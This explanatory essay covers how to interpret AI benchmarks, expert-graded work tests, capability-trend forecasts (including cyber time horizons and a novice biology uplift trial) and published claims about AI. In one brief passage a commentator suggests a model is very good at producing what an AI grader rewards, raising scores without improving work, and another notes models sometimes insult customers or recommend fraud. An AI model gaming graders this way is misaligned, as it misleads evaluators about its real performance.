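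The two tests differ mainly in how much the model has to do. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* points out that GDPval's prompts include all the necessary details. Many of its tasks also involve writing and office work, which models were already good at. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take longer and require many kinds of software. Both scores were accurate for their own tasks, but in 2025 someone could have used GDPval to argue that AI was about to replace professionals, or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it was nowhere near doing so.

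OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% fewer tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). These gains show progress between versions but not how often a client would accept the work.

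Expert grading also has limits. According to Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, experts on the original GDPval agreed about which piece of work was better only about 70% of the time. Much of the difference between two decent reports is a matter of taste. The podcast also notes that 2.7% of the models' losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. For a model that loses half its comparisons, that is about one task in 75. Such errors barely change an average score, even though an employer would remember them.

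SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, objects to GDPval's choice of fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test of frontier models should focus on the work where those models are most valuable, since much of the economy can't justify paying for them. The paper's test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, trading and law. When it came out in early November, the best model completed 12% of the work, according to Under30CEO, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In one finance task, the model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company.

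Adding these tests to Epoch AI's result doesn't produce a clear winner between the two leading models.

| Test | Kind of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Research, design and data tools | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| Agents' Last Exam (reported by OpenAI) | Long professional tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra ahead by 5.5 points |
| Harvey LAB-AA (reported by OpenAI) | Legal work with detailed briefs | GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often |
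| GDPx | Eleven high-value fields | GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but weak at software engineering |

OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the comparison on Agents' Last Exam is uneven because Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum, and Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks that Astra's covers. But SemiAnalysis also ranked Astra first, so OpenAI's selection can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that "real work" isn't a single ability, so a firm should give most weight to the test that most resembles its own work.

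### Novices in a biology laboratory

All these tests measure what a model produces alone, but many risks and benefits depend on what people can do with its help. Frontier models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, including tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. These results have raised fears that the models could help beginners misuse biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked on a core set of five tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The few earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

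The models made no significant difference. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. On cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but that difference could also be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, because only nine people finished the core tasks. By a rough calculation, AI could have lowered the completion rate by as much as nine percentage points or raised it by as much as six, and a rise of six would nearly double it. Pooling the individual tasks gave a best estimate of 1.4 times as much success with AI, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

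The result also belongs to a particular configuration, namely the frontier models of mid-2025 with novices doing the prompting. Fable 5.2 came out more than a year later, and a skilled misuser could get more from any model than a beginner could. A government can't use the trial to conclude that current models are safe. It can conclude that a high score on biology questions doesn't establish how much a model helps at the bench. (Researchers at Oxford found a similar gap between models' medical knowledge and the benefit to people who asked them for health advice.)

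### Why high scores don't carry over

Benchmarks usually give the model everything it needs, but much of a job consists of finding out what is needed. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of emails an employee received. Models write well, but they couldn't answer an enquiry about a job without knowing whether the employee wanted it and when he was free, or follow up a conversation without knowing what he had discussed. Access to calendars and records would remove some of these obstacles. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their work on GDPval. The same model may therefore be useful at a firm with good records and disappointing at one where important facts aren't written down.

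Task length explains AI's success or failure less reliably than it seems to. Success on software tasks falls as they get longer, as METR's time horizons assume, but the Center for AI Safety found no such fall on freelance projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A manager who gives AI only short jobs could therefore choose jobs it does badly.

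Unclear standards are harder to overcome. In Epoch AI's tests, models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that required judgement, which fits Karpathy's point about work that a computer can check. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even when given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, while a human designer made a simple one. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which would raise its scores on some tests without improving its work.

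Checking an AI's work also takes time. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, checking an AI's version takes one, and the person has to start again if the version is unusable. At a success rate of 21%, the average time with AI is 4 hours 10 minutes, so using it wastes time. At 41%, the average falls to about 3 hours 20 minutes. If checking takes two hours instead of one, AI saves time only when it succeeds more than half the time. A model's scores can therefore rise for years with little effect on a workplace, until one more improvement makes the model worth using. In practice, a flawed draft often saves some work, which makes the change less abrupt.

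People also arrange their work around what a tool can do. Epoch AI's polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Someone who gives a model only the parts it does well may gain a lot from it, even if its automation rate is low. But Justified Posteriors discusses the argument that much office work is social coordination, so a model that writes every report and slide could still leave most of a manager's job untouched. A test that gives an AI a folder of files and waits for the result captures neither effect.

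### Whether work tests are good enough to use

A defender of ordinary benchmarks can reply that work tests have worse problems. They are slow to grade because people have to do it, and they cover little of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 benchmarks and found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had even one task with at least five test prompts. Those included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, the best-covered field, but only 12 of 89 in healthcare. (Mercor sells expert-made data to AI developers, so it benefits if people think more benchmarks are needed.) Like all scores, work-test results also depend on the configuration. In GDPx, for instance, safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity and biology.

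These are good reasons to keep using benchmarks for quick comparisons, but a benchmark score can't replace evidence about work. A benchmark with 5,000 questions gives a precise score, but it may measure the wrong thing. The dependence on configuration is also easier to handle in a work test, because a firm can test with its own files, its usual software and the amount of supervision it can provide. Epoch AI's rule of one attempt with no help is right for measuring full automation, but too strict for an office where a colleague would comment on the first draft.

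A tester can track new models with a fast benchmark or an automated judge, and add a slower test, in which people grade a sample of real work, whenever a new generation arrives. The human grading is essential because the link between scores and performance at real work can change between generations. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge matched human graders on older models but overestimated two newer ones by a factor of two to three.

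Firms can run a small test of this kind themselves. Under30CEO suggests collecting five real tasks and giving each product the same messy files that a new employee would receive. Five tasks are enough to find large differences. If one product succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, the better one will score higher in 86% of five-task tests. If the rates are 70% and 60%, it will score higher in only about half, with the rest split evenly between ties and wins for the worse product. Detecting that smaller difference reliably would take about 350 tasks per product, more than the Remote Labor Index contains. With only five tasks, reading the failures is more useful than counting them. A report with one wrong date and a report that misses the main finding both count as failures, but an employee can correct the date in a minute.

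## Turning an indicator into a forecast

Many people look up benchmark scores because they want to know what AI will be able to do in a year or two. The usual method is to plot an indicator's past values against time, fit a line, and extend it until it reaches a level that seems important. For a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is

months to wait = d × log₂(T / h).

Here h is the current horizon, T is the length of task that matters, and d is the doubling time in months. If models can now do two-hour tasks and the horizon doubles every six months, they will reach 16-hour tasks after three doublings, or 18 months.

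The arithmetic is easy, but the forecast depends on seven choices: the indicator, the models, the budget, the success rate, the start date, the shape of the curve and the threshold. Two forecasters can make all seven sensibly and still get dates that are years apart.

### An indicator with a past and a future

An indicator is useful for forecasting only if it has a long record and room to rise. The Remote Labor Index is close to real work, but it dates from October 2025, so its record is short. The ECI and METR's time horizons cover several years but are further from most people's jobs. Percentages on a single benchmark soon get close to 100% and can't rise much further.

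The oldest scores deserve as much checking as the newest, because they also determine the slope. YafahEdelman, who works on the ECI, objected to a trend based on a rival index from Artificial Analysis because the index labelled some older models' scores as estimates without making clear where they came from.

### Which models enter the trend

A forecaster who follows the wrong models can mistake rapid progress for a stall. Suppose a company alternates between releasing strong models, which it soon limits to an expensive plan, and cheap models, which become the default in its app. The scores below are invented and use a scale like the ECI.

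| Date | New model | Its score | Default product | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Osprey 1 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| May 2025 | Osprey 1 Lite | 137 | 137 | 140 |
| September 2025 | Osprey 2 | 149 | 137 | 149 |
| January 2026 | Osprey 2 Lite | 141 | 141 | 149 |
| May 2026 | Osprey 3 | 158 | 141 | 158 |

Over 16 months, the default product's score rises by one point and the best model's by 18. If both trends continue in a straight line, the best model will reach 165 in about six months and the default in 32 years. If the company then makes Osprey 3 the default, the default's score jumps 17 points in a day, although the company's best model hasn't changed.

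Something similar happened with ChatGPT, whose free users had GPT-3.5 until May 2024, when OpenAI gave them limited access to GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 score 113, 118 and 114, and GPT-4o scores 129. Anyone who followed the free product would have seen no clear progress and then a jump of about 15 points. But OpenAI's best model had improved by less than three points since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

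The gap can be just as large between models with almost the same name. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant 12 days later. GPT-5.5 scores 159, while GPT-5.5 Instant scores 144, which the best models had passed in early 2025. The recommended model isn't necessarily the strongest either. As Zvi notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic advises customers to use Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks.

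The usual remedy is a best-so-far line, which rises only when a new model beats every earlier one, so cheap releases can't lower the trend. But a forecaster still has to decide how to treat the flat stretches between records and whether to count every small upgrade. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried four methods: record-setting models only, main numbered releases only, the best score on each day, and a smooth line between records. The smooth line keeps a company from appearing to progress faster just because it releases models more often. All four methods led to the same broad conclusions.

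Unreleased models are harder to handle because including them can distort a trend. In November 2026, METR assessed how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Including them is reasonable for judging the current frontier, but if a series includes internal models for 2026 and only public ones for 2024, the change in which models are counted makes the trend line steeper.

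### GPT-4's year at the top

A best-so-far line can also mislead. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. By Epoch AI's count, 17 more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days.

A forecaster who extended the flat line in February 2024 would have predicted a best score of about 126 for the end of that year. The actual figure was 143. The record had stayed flat mainly because GPT-4 was so far ahead of rival models, which were improving quickly. The best rival model in Epoch AI's data scored 115 in May 2023, 121 in August and 127 the following February. Plotting the best model from each of several companies would have shown this progress.

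The length of GPT-4's lead also depends on what counts as a change of leader. Epoch AI counts any increase, so Claude 3 Opus took the lead by only 0.3 points, even though the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130. If a new leader's interval had to lie entirely above the old leader's, GPT-4 would have led for 18 months, until OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI also notes that later revisions of the index can shift old scores slightly. Narrow leads are therefore weak evidence about whether progress has stopped.

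### How the token budget changes the trend

The UK AI Security Institute's work on cybersecurity shows how quickly an estimated trend can change. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures 80% time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 8 and the second by about 34. The new estimate did not depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was dropped.

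That check couldn't show how the next models would perform. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI said it was unclear whether they had begun a new, faster trend. AISI could no longer find out using its existing tasks, because only six took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens.

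The token limit keeps results comparable over the years, but it also makes the measured trend slower. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend for models released over the previous year became about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A doubling time measured under one token budget therefore doesn't show how fast AI is progressing in general.

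#### The wait for a 160-hour task

The difference becomes large when extending the trends to long tasks. For example, the threshold might be a cyber task that takes an expert 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

With 2.5 million tokens, the horizon starts at 2 hours and doubles every 4.7 months. To reach 160 hours, it has to double log₂(160/2) = 6.3 times, which takes about 30 months. With 50 million tokens, it starts at 14 hours and has to double only 3.5 times. If the trend is also 60% steeper, each doubling takes 4.7/1.6 = 2.9 months, so the horizon reaches 160 hours in about 10 months. The higher starting point alone would shorten the time to about 17 months, and the steeper trend alone would shorten it to about 19.

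This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because it combines estimates from different periods. The 4.7-month figure describes progress from late 2024 to February 2026, while the 60% comes from a later analysis of one year's models. The 14-hour horizon is also longer than the longest task in the suite, which took 12 hours when AISI described the suite earlier in 2026.

Both budgets may be too small for a 160-hour task. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour and billions for work that takes a week. In a test with a limit of 50 million tokens, a model might never succeed at month-long work, however good it is. Forecasting when people will be able to use AI for such work also requires estimating how many tokens they will be able to afford.

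### The success rate and the start date

Requiring a higher success rate makes the forecast date later, and how much later depends on how steeply success falls with task length. Under the curve METR fits, with a slope of 1, a model's 80% horizon is 1/4 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. AISI estimates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If the other horizons grow at the same rate, models reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about 8 months after they reach 50%, and 99% about 28 months after they reach 50%. The 28-month figure is very uncertain because it relies on a part of the curve that METR's tasks barely test.

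The choice of success rate can also change whether a model seems to be ahead of the trend. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success but on it or slightly below at 80%. Someone who looked only at the 50% chart might have reported a speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* describes the 80% chart as looking a lot like stagnation after GPT-4, followed by a rapid rise and a return to the earlier slope, and a single straight line would hide those changes of pace.

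The forecast also depends on the trend's start date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, in which the cyber horizon doubled every 9.8 months measured from 2019 and every 5.7 months measured from 2024. With two million tokens, the best models could do three-hour tasks half the time. From there, models would reach 160-hour tasks in 56 months at the slower rate and 33 months at the faster one.

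Starting the trend line early provides more data and makes the estimate less sensitive to a few lucky releases, but it also includes models built by methods that companies have since replaced. Starting it late makes sense if there was an identifiable change at that point, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Choosing the start date because the line looks steepest from there would exaggerate progress.

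### Jumps that come from the metric

Before choosing the shape of the curve, a forecaster should check whether a jump in the data comes from how the test counts success. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and one mistake fails the whole task. Five successive models get each step right with the probabilities below.

| Model | Steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
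| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |

The share of correct steps rises by ten points from each model to the next. The share of correct tasks stays near zero for the first three models and then rises sharply, even though the share of correct steps rises no faster between C and E than before.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which were missing in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. More than 92% of the reported cases in one large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. On arithmetic with GPT-3 models, a score based on exact answers jumped as the models grew, while a score that gave credit for nearly correct digits rose smoothly. Schaeffer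 and colleagues also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

Later work showed that the choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden jump in scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text during training. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model assigns to a few specific wrong answers. That probability can change unpredictably as models grow, even when the probability of the right answer rises smoothly.

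A smooth metric can hide a jump that matters, so it isn't always the better choice. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps. An agent that completes 31 of them scores 97% on steps but has still failed to take over the network, so the next small rise in the average score might come from the first successful attack.

It is usually sensible to forecast the smooth quantity and then convert it into the one people care about. In the invented example, a forecaster working when model C was the latest could have used the steady rise in correct steps to predict that model E would finish about 35% of tasks. The whole-task completion rates of 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8% would have been far less helpful on their own.

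### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

The biggest dispute about the ECI is over whether to fit its trend with a straight line or a bent one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

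The speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the bend could have come any time between March 2023 and August 2024. That whole range falls before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. This may be because the fitted lines have to meet. If scores jumped in September, the fitted line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the new level.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report used a stronger test. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, using only the data up to a given date. It then checked each curve's predictions against the results from the following months, with the main comparison at six months. It repeated the test after adding the next result to the data. This method shows when a curve that fits old data best is poor at predicting new results.

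The report covered four indicators: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. The first three showed acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate couldn't be established. In an update with data from September 2026, the ECI's best score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others.

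#### Tests built around what models do well

Lewis doubts that the ECI's bend shows a real acceleration. The bend coincides with the arrival of the newer benchmarks, which may test what reasoning models do best. In that case, those models could have scored above the old trend even if AI as a whole was improving at the same rate as before.

Lewis suspects that METR's time horizons, which seem to confirm the acceleration independently, have the same fault. About the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that require many such actions. As in the ten-step example, a small gain on single actions becomes a much larger gain on a long job. Models moved from the short tasks to the long ones at about the time the trend became steeper, so steady progress could have produced a bend where METR joined the two kinds of test.

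WeirdML showed no acceleration, but both sides can explain this. Epoch AI points out that models get only five attempts and no outside tools on WeirdML, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Lewis treats WeirdML as a rough control because it is a single benchmark whose mix of tasks doesn't change, and his explanation predicts no acceleration in that case.

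The 2026 scores offer a partial test. At the end of 2025, the best model in Epoch AI's first analysis scored 154. Adding a year of progress at the old rate gives about 162 for November 2026, and the faster rate gives about 169. The actual score was 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. A forecaster who accepted the acceleration would have predicted the index much more accurately. This doesn't refute Lewis, because an index that increasingly favours the strengths of new models would also keep rising quickly. A stronger test would give models from every year the same tasks, with a wide range of difficulty and chosen without regard to what recent models do well.

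#### Whether a faster pace would last

The acceleration could be real but temporary. In a forum comment, Popst argues that companies may be scaling up new training methods from a very low base. A company that spends $1 million on a method can increase that spending a hundredfold within a few years, but it can't easily do the same from $1 billion. Popst also notes that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools could plausibly have been helping researchers, so AI improving itself can't have caused the early acceleration.

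*Over eight months of progress in two* raises the same possibility about Mythos Preview. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it, progress might return to a slower pace with later models. Part of the jump might also come from using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, if the company optimises its models for the tests it includes.

The scores up to November 2026 show no return to a slower pace, but they can't rule one out. Ho and colleagues warn that real accelerations may also be gradual, in which case looking for a single bend is the wrong method. Gradual changes are hard to see in short records. If an index stands at 150, 154 and 159 in successive half-years, a straight line fits every value to within half a point and gives 177 two years later. If the index instead keeps gaining one point more each half-year than in the last, as it did over those three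 values, it reaches 189 by then.

### The threshold taken to matter

No ECI score marks the point at which AI can replace an employee or carry out a cyberattack. Linking a score to such an event requires other evidence, and the link is often weak. Hong found that the two models with the highest ECI scores did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of its tasks, so someone who had decided in advance that a score of 170 meant "as good as an employee" would have been wrong.

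The same difficulty applies to time horizons, even though they look easier to interpret because they are in hours. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that models would have horizons of about six months in early 2028 if the recent pace continued, and says this would probably be enough to double the speed of research and development inside AI companies. The claim about doubling is a judgement about how companies work, and tests of software tasks can't confirm it.

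On an exponential trend, doubling the threshold delays the forecast by only one doubling time. Raising it from 160 hours to 320 adds 4.7 months at AISI's February rate. An error in the doubling time can shift the forecast more. If the true doubling time is 8 months instead of 4.7, the wait for a 160-hour task rises from 30 months to 51. On a straight-line trend, each extra point on the threshold adds the same amount of time, so raising the ECI threshold from 180 to 190 adds about nine months.

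### How dated forecasts have turned out

The best evidence about a forecasting method is its track record. Few published forecasts give both an indicator and a date, but those that do have overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | About 75% in August 2025 and 81% in February 2026 | Too fast |
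| AI 2027, April 2025 | 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 | 61% at the end of September 2025 | Too fast |
| METR's seven-month doubling, March 2025 | 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours by November 2025 | 4.9 hours | Too slow |
| AISI's eight-month doubling, November 2025 | Slower growth in the cyber horizon | New estimate of 4.7 months, which later models exceeded | Too slow |
| Epoch AI's ECI trend, September 2026 | 168 by mid-November 2026 | 174 | Too slow |

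The third and fifth rows extend published trends that were not necessarily presented as predictions. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high partly because some of the benchmark's problems were faulty. The highest honest score was about 83.6%, so reaching 85% required passing some faulty tests. Any forecast of a score close to 100% also depends on the quality of the benchmark's answer key.

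The forecast from METR's trend was wrong for a different reason. The seven-month doubling time came from models going back to 2019, and the best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Among models released since 2024, the horizon seemed to double roughly every four months. That rate would have given 4.8 hours for November 2025, which was almost exactly right, but it would have predicted badly if progress in 2024 had been unusually fast.

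Epoch AI's September trend is easier to judge because it came with a 90% interval, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record in mid-November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the upper edge of that interval. The trend rises 14 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. Epoch AI has revised the index since September, so part of that lead may come from the new version.

The same trend line is fitted to models' scores on their release dates, and it climbs by more than a point a month while the best score stays flat between records. The best score can therefore be below the line even if progress hasn't slowed. In mid-August it had been two points below, but Claude Fable 5, which held the record, had been half a point above the line on its release in June. The gap showed only that two months had passed without a new record.

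Five forecasts are too few to show which indicator is best, and several concern the same surge of progress. They do suggest that the intervals around a trend should be wide. An interval calculated from past scores accounts for scatter around the trend, but it can't fully account for changes in the trend itself.

### A procedure for reporting a forecast

A forecaster should make the choices before looking at the answers they produce, and should publish more than one result. These steps make the dependence on each choice visible:

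1. Describe the event in words that a stranger could check later, such as "a public model completes a 160-hour cyber task in at least four of five attempts, for under $10,000". Explain separately why the event would matter.
2. Choose at least two indicators that don't share most of their tasks. METR's time horizons are part of the ECI, so these two aren't independent.
3. Apply one rule for including models, released or not, at every date.
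4. Calculate the trend at two budgets and two success rates. If the larger budget makes it steeper, try a still larger one before treating the slope as a property of AI.
5. Use at least two start dates and two shapes of curve. Hide the last six months of data, check how well each version predicts them, and drop those that do badly.
6. Publish every surviving date with the choices that produced it. An average would hide the disagreement.
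7. Save the data and the version of the index, say which result would change the forecast, and grade it when the date arrives.

Four sets of published estimates give the following waits for the 160-hour cyber task, each measured from the first half of 2026 or shortly after.

| Basis | Success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, trend since 2019, 2 million tokens | 50% | 3 hours | 9.8 months | 56 months |
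| Lyptus, trend since 2024, 2 million tokens | 50% | 3 hours | 5.7 months | 33 months |
| AISI, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 2 hours | 4.7 months | 30 months |
| AISI, 50 million tokens | 80% | 14 hours | 2.9 months | 10 months |

The longest wait is more than five times the shortest. A government planning its cyber defences has good reason to plan for a wait of 10 months, because attackers can buy more than 2.5 million tokens and being late could do serious harm. A company deciding whether to replace its security staff should give more weight to the longer waits. It also needs evidence about reliability above 80%, which none of the four rows provides.

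## Judging a published claim about what AI can do

Most people hear about AI research through headlines such as "AI can diagnose rare diseases" or "AI can't do legal research". These leave out the details that determine what the result means. Five questions help to recover them, and the study's methods section is the best place to look for the answers:

1. Which model did the researchers test, down to the exact version?
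2. When did they test it?
3. Which settings did they use, including reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts?
4. Against whom did they compare it?
5. How far does the conclusion go beyond those conditions?

The warning signs differ depending on whether the claim is that AI can do something or that it can't.

| Question | Warning sign for "AI can" | Warning sign for "AI can't" |
|---|---|---|
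| Which model? | The reader has no access to it | It is small, free or unnamed |
| When? | The test questions are older than the model, which may have seen the answers | Much stronger models have come out since |
| Which settings? | The researchers counted the best of many attempts | The model had no tools or little time to reason |
| Against whom? | The human rivals were novices, or couldn't use their normal tools | Nobody checked whether people would also fail |
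| How far does it go? | From exam questions to a whole profession | From one model to all of AI |

For example, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a fifth of answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". BMJ (2026) describes a test of the same five chatbots, which researchers ran in February 2025, 16 months before Houston's article. They asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five subjects, including cancer and vaccines, and worded the questions to push it towards misinformation. Such questions are good for finding weaknesses, but the result doesn't measure the error rate for everyday health questions or the performance of models released after the test.

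### How far research lags behind the best models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) asked similar questions about thousands of papers. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of research, and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They then used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task. Many were about medicine, and others covered law, education, programming and scientific reasoning.

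For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the ECI score of the best model it tested from the score of the best public model on the test date. They could do this for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it widened by 4.07 points a year. The best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was roughly ten months behind. About 17% of papers tested the best model available.

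Researchers keep using old models long after their release. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a separate survey of 11,628 papers on language models in medicine, which found that the time between a model's release and the study's publication was growing.

#### The three parts of the gap

A paper can fall behind in three ways. The researchers may have tested an older model after a better one had come out. They may have tested a weaker sibling, a smaller or cheaper member of a model family such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger one such as GPT-4o was available. Or they may not have reported their settings, so readers can't tell how much of the model's ability the test drew out.

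One study can have several of these problems. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes a study of the ethics of AI therapy that used GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-3 predates ChatGPT, and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model.

Gringras and Salahshoor measure the first two parts in ECI points. For the third, they can only count how often papers report each setting.

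| What the paper reports | Share | Papers checked |
|---|---|---|
| The date of the test, in the full text | 18.4% | 4,757 |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 2.2% | 1,044 on models that can reason |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 21.2% | 524 on models that can reason |
| Every setting that applies, in the full text | 1.2% | 3,052 |

The 21.2% is a fairer measure than the 2.2% of what a careful reader can find out, because abstracts are short and rarely include settings. Reporting also varies between journals. In an earlier review of 159 papers from leading medical journals, about half gave the date the researchers queried the model.

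#### Conclusions about "AI" in general

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class, instead of the models tested. The DeepSeek model flagged only about 42% of abstracts, but it made mistakes. In a sample that two people had also coded, it caught about 76% of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. A simple correction gives

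(0.42 − 0.05) / (0.76 − 0.05) = 0.52.

Their own correction is more elaborate but gives almost the same figure, with a 95% interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. The estimate also depends on human judgement, since using only one coder's labels changes it to 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. The upward trend is clearer than the estimate itself, with the odds of a general conclusion rising by about 23% with each year of publication.

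If researchers test the leading models from six companies and all of them fail in the same way, they have some grounds for a general conclusion about "current AI". Gringras and Salahshoor count such a paper the same way as one that tested a single cheap model.

They also counted papers with all three kinds of problem. These papers tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, had a weakness in the model's setup or the reporting of its settings, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. In fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers met all three conditions. The share rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing comparison is enough to meet the third.

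### How much the 10.45 points depend on assumptions

The median gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't state. Where a date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Only 746 of the 12,668 papers stated a usable date, and the median gap among those was 3.52 points.

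There are two likely reasons for the difference. Researchers who record their dates may also take more care to use a recent model. Or the assumed 180 days may be too short, in which case the calculation compares many models with rivals that didn't exist at the time of the test. Changing this assumption changes the results a lot.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap | Widening per year |
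|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap is positive and growing in every row, so its direction is much better established than its size. Even the direction is partly guaranteed, because a model can hardly score above the best model of its time. As Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, a test of whether the median gap is above zero was therefore almost certain to succeed.

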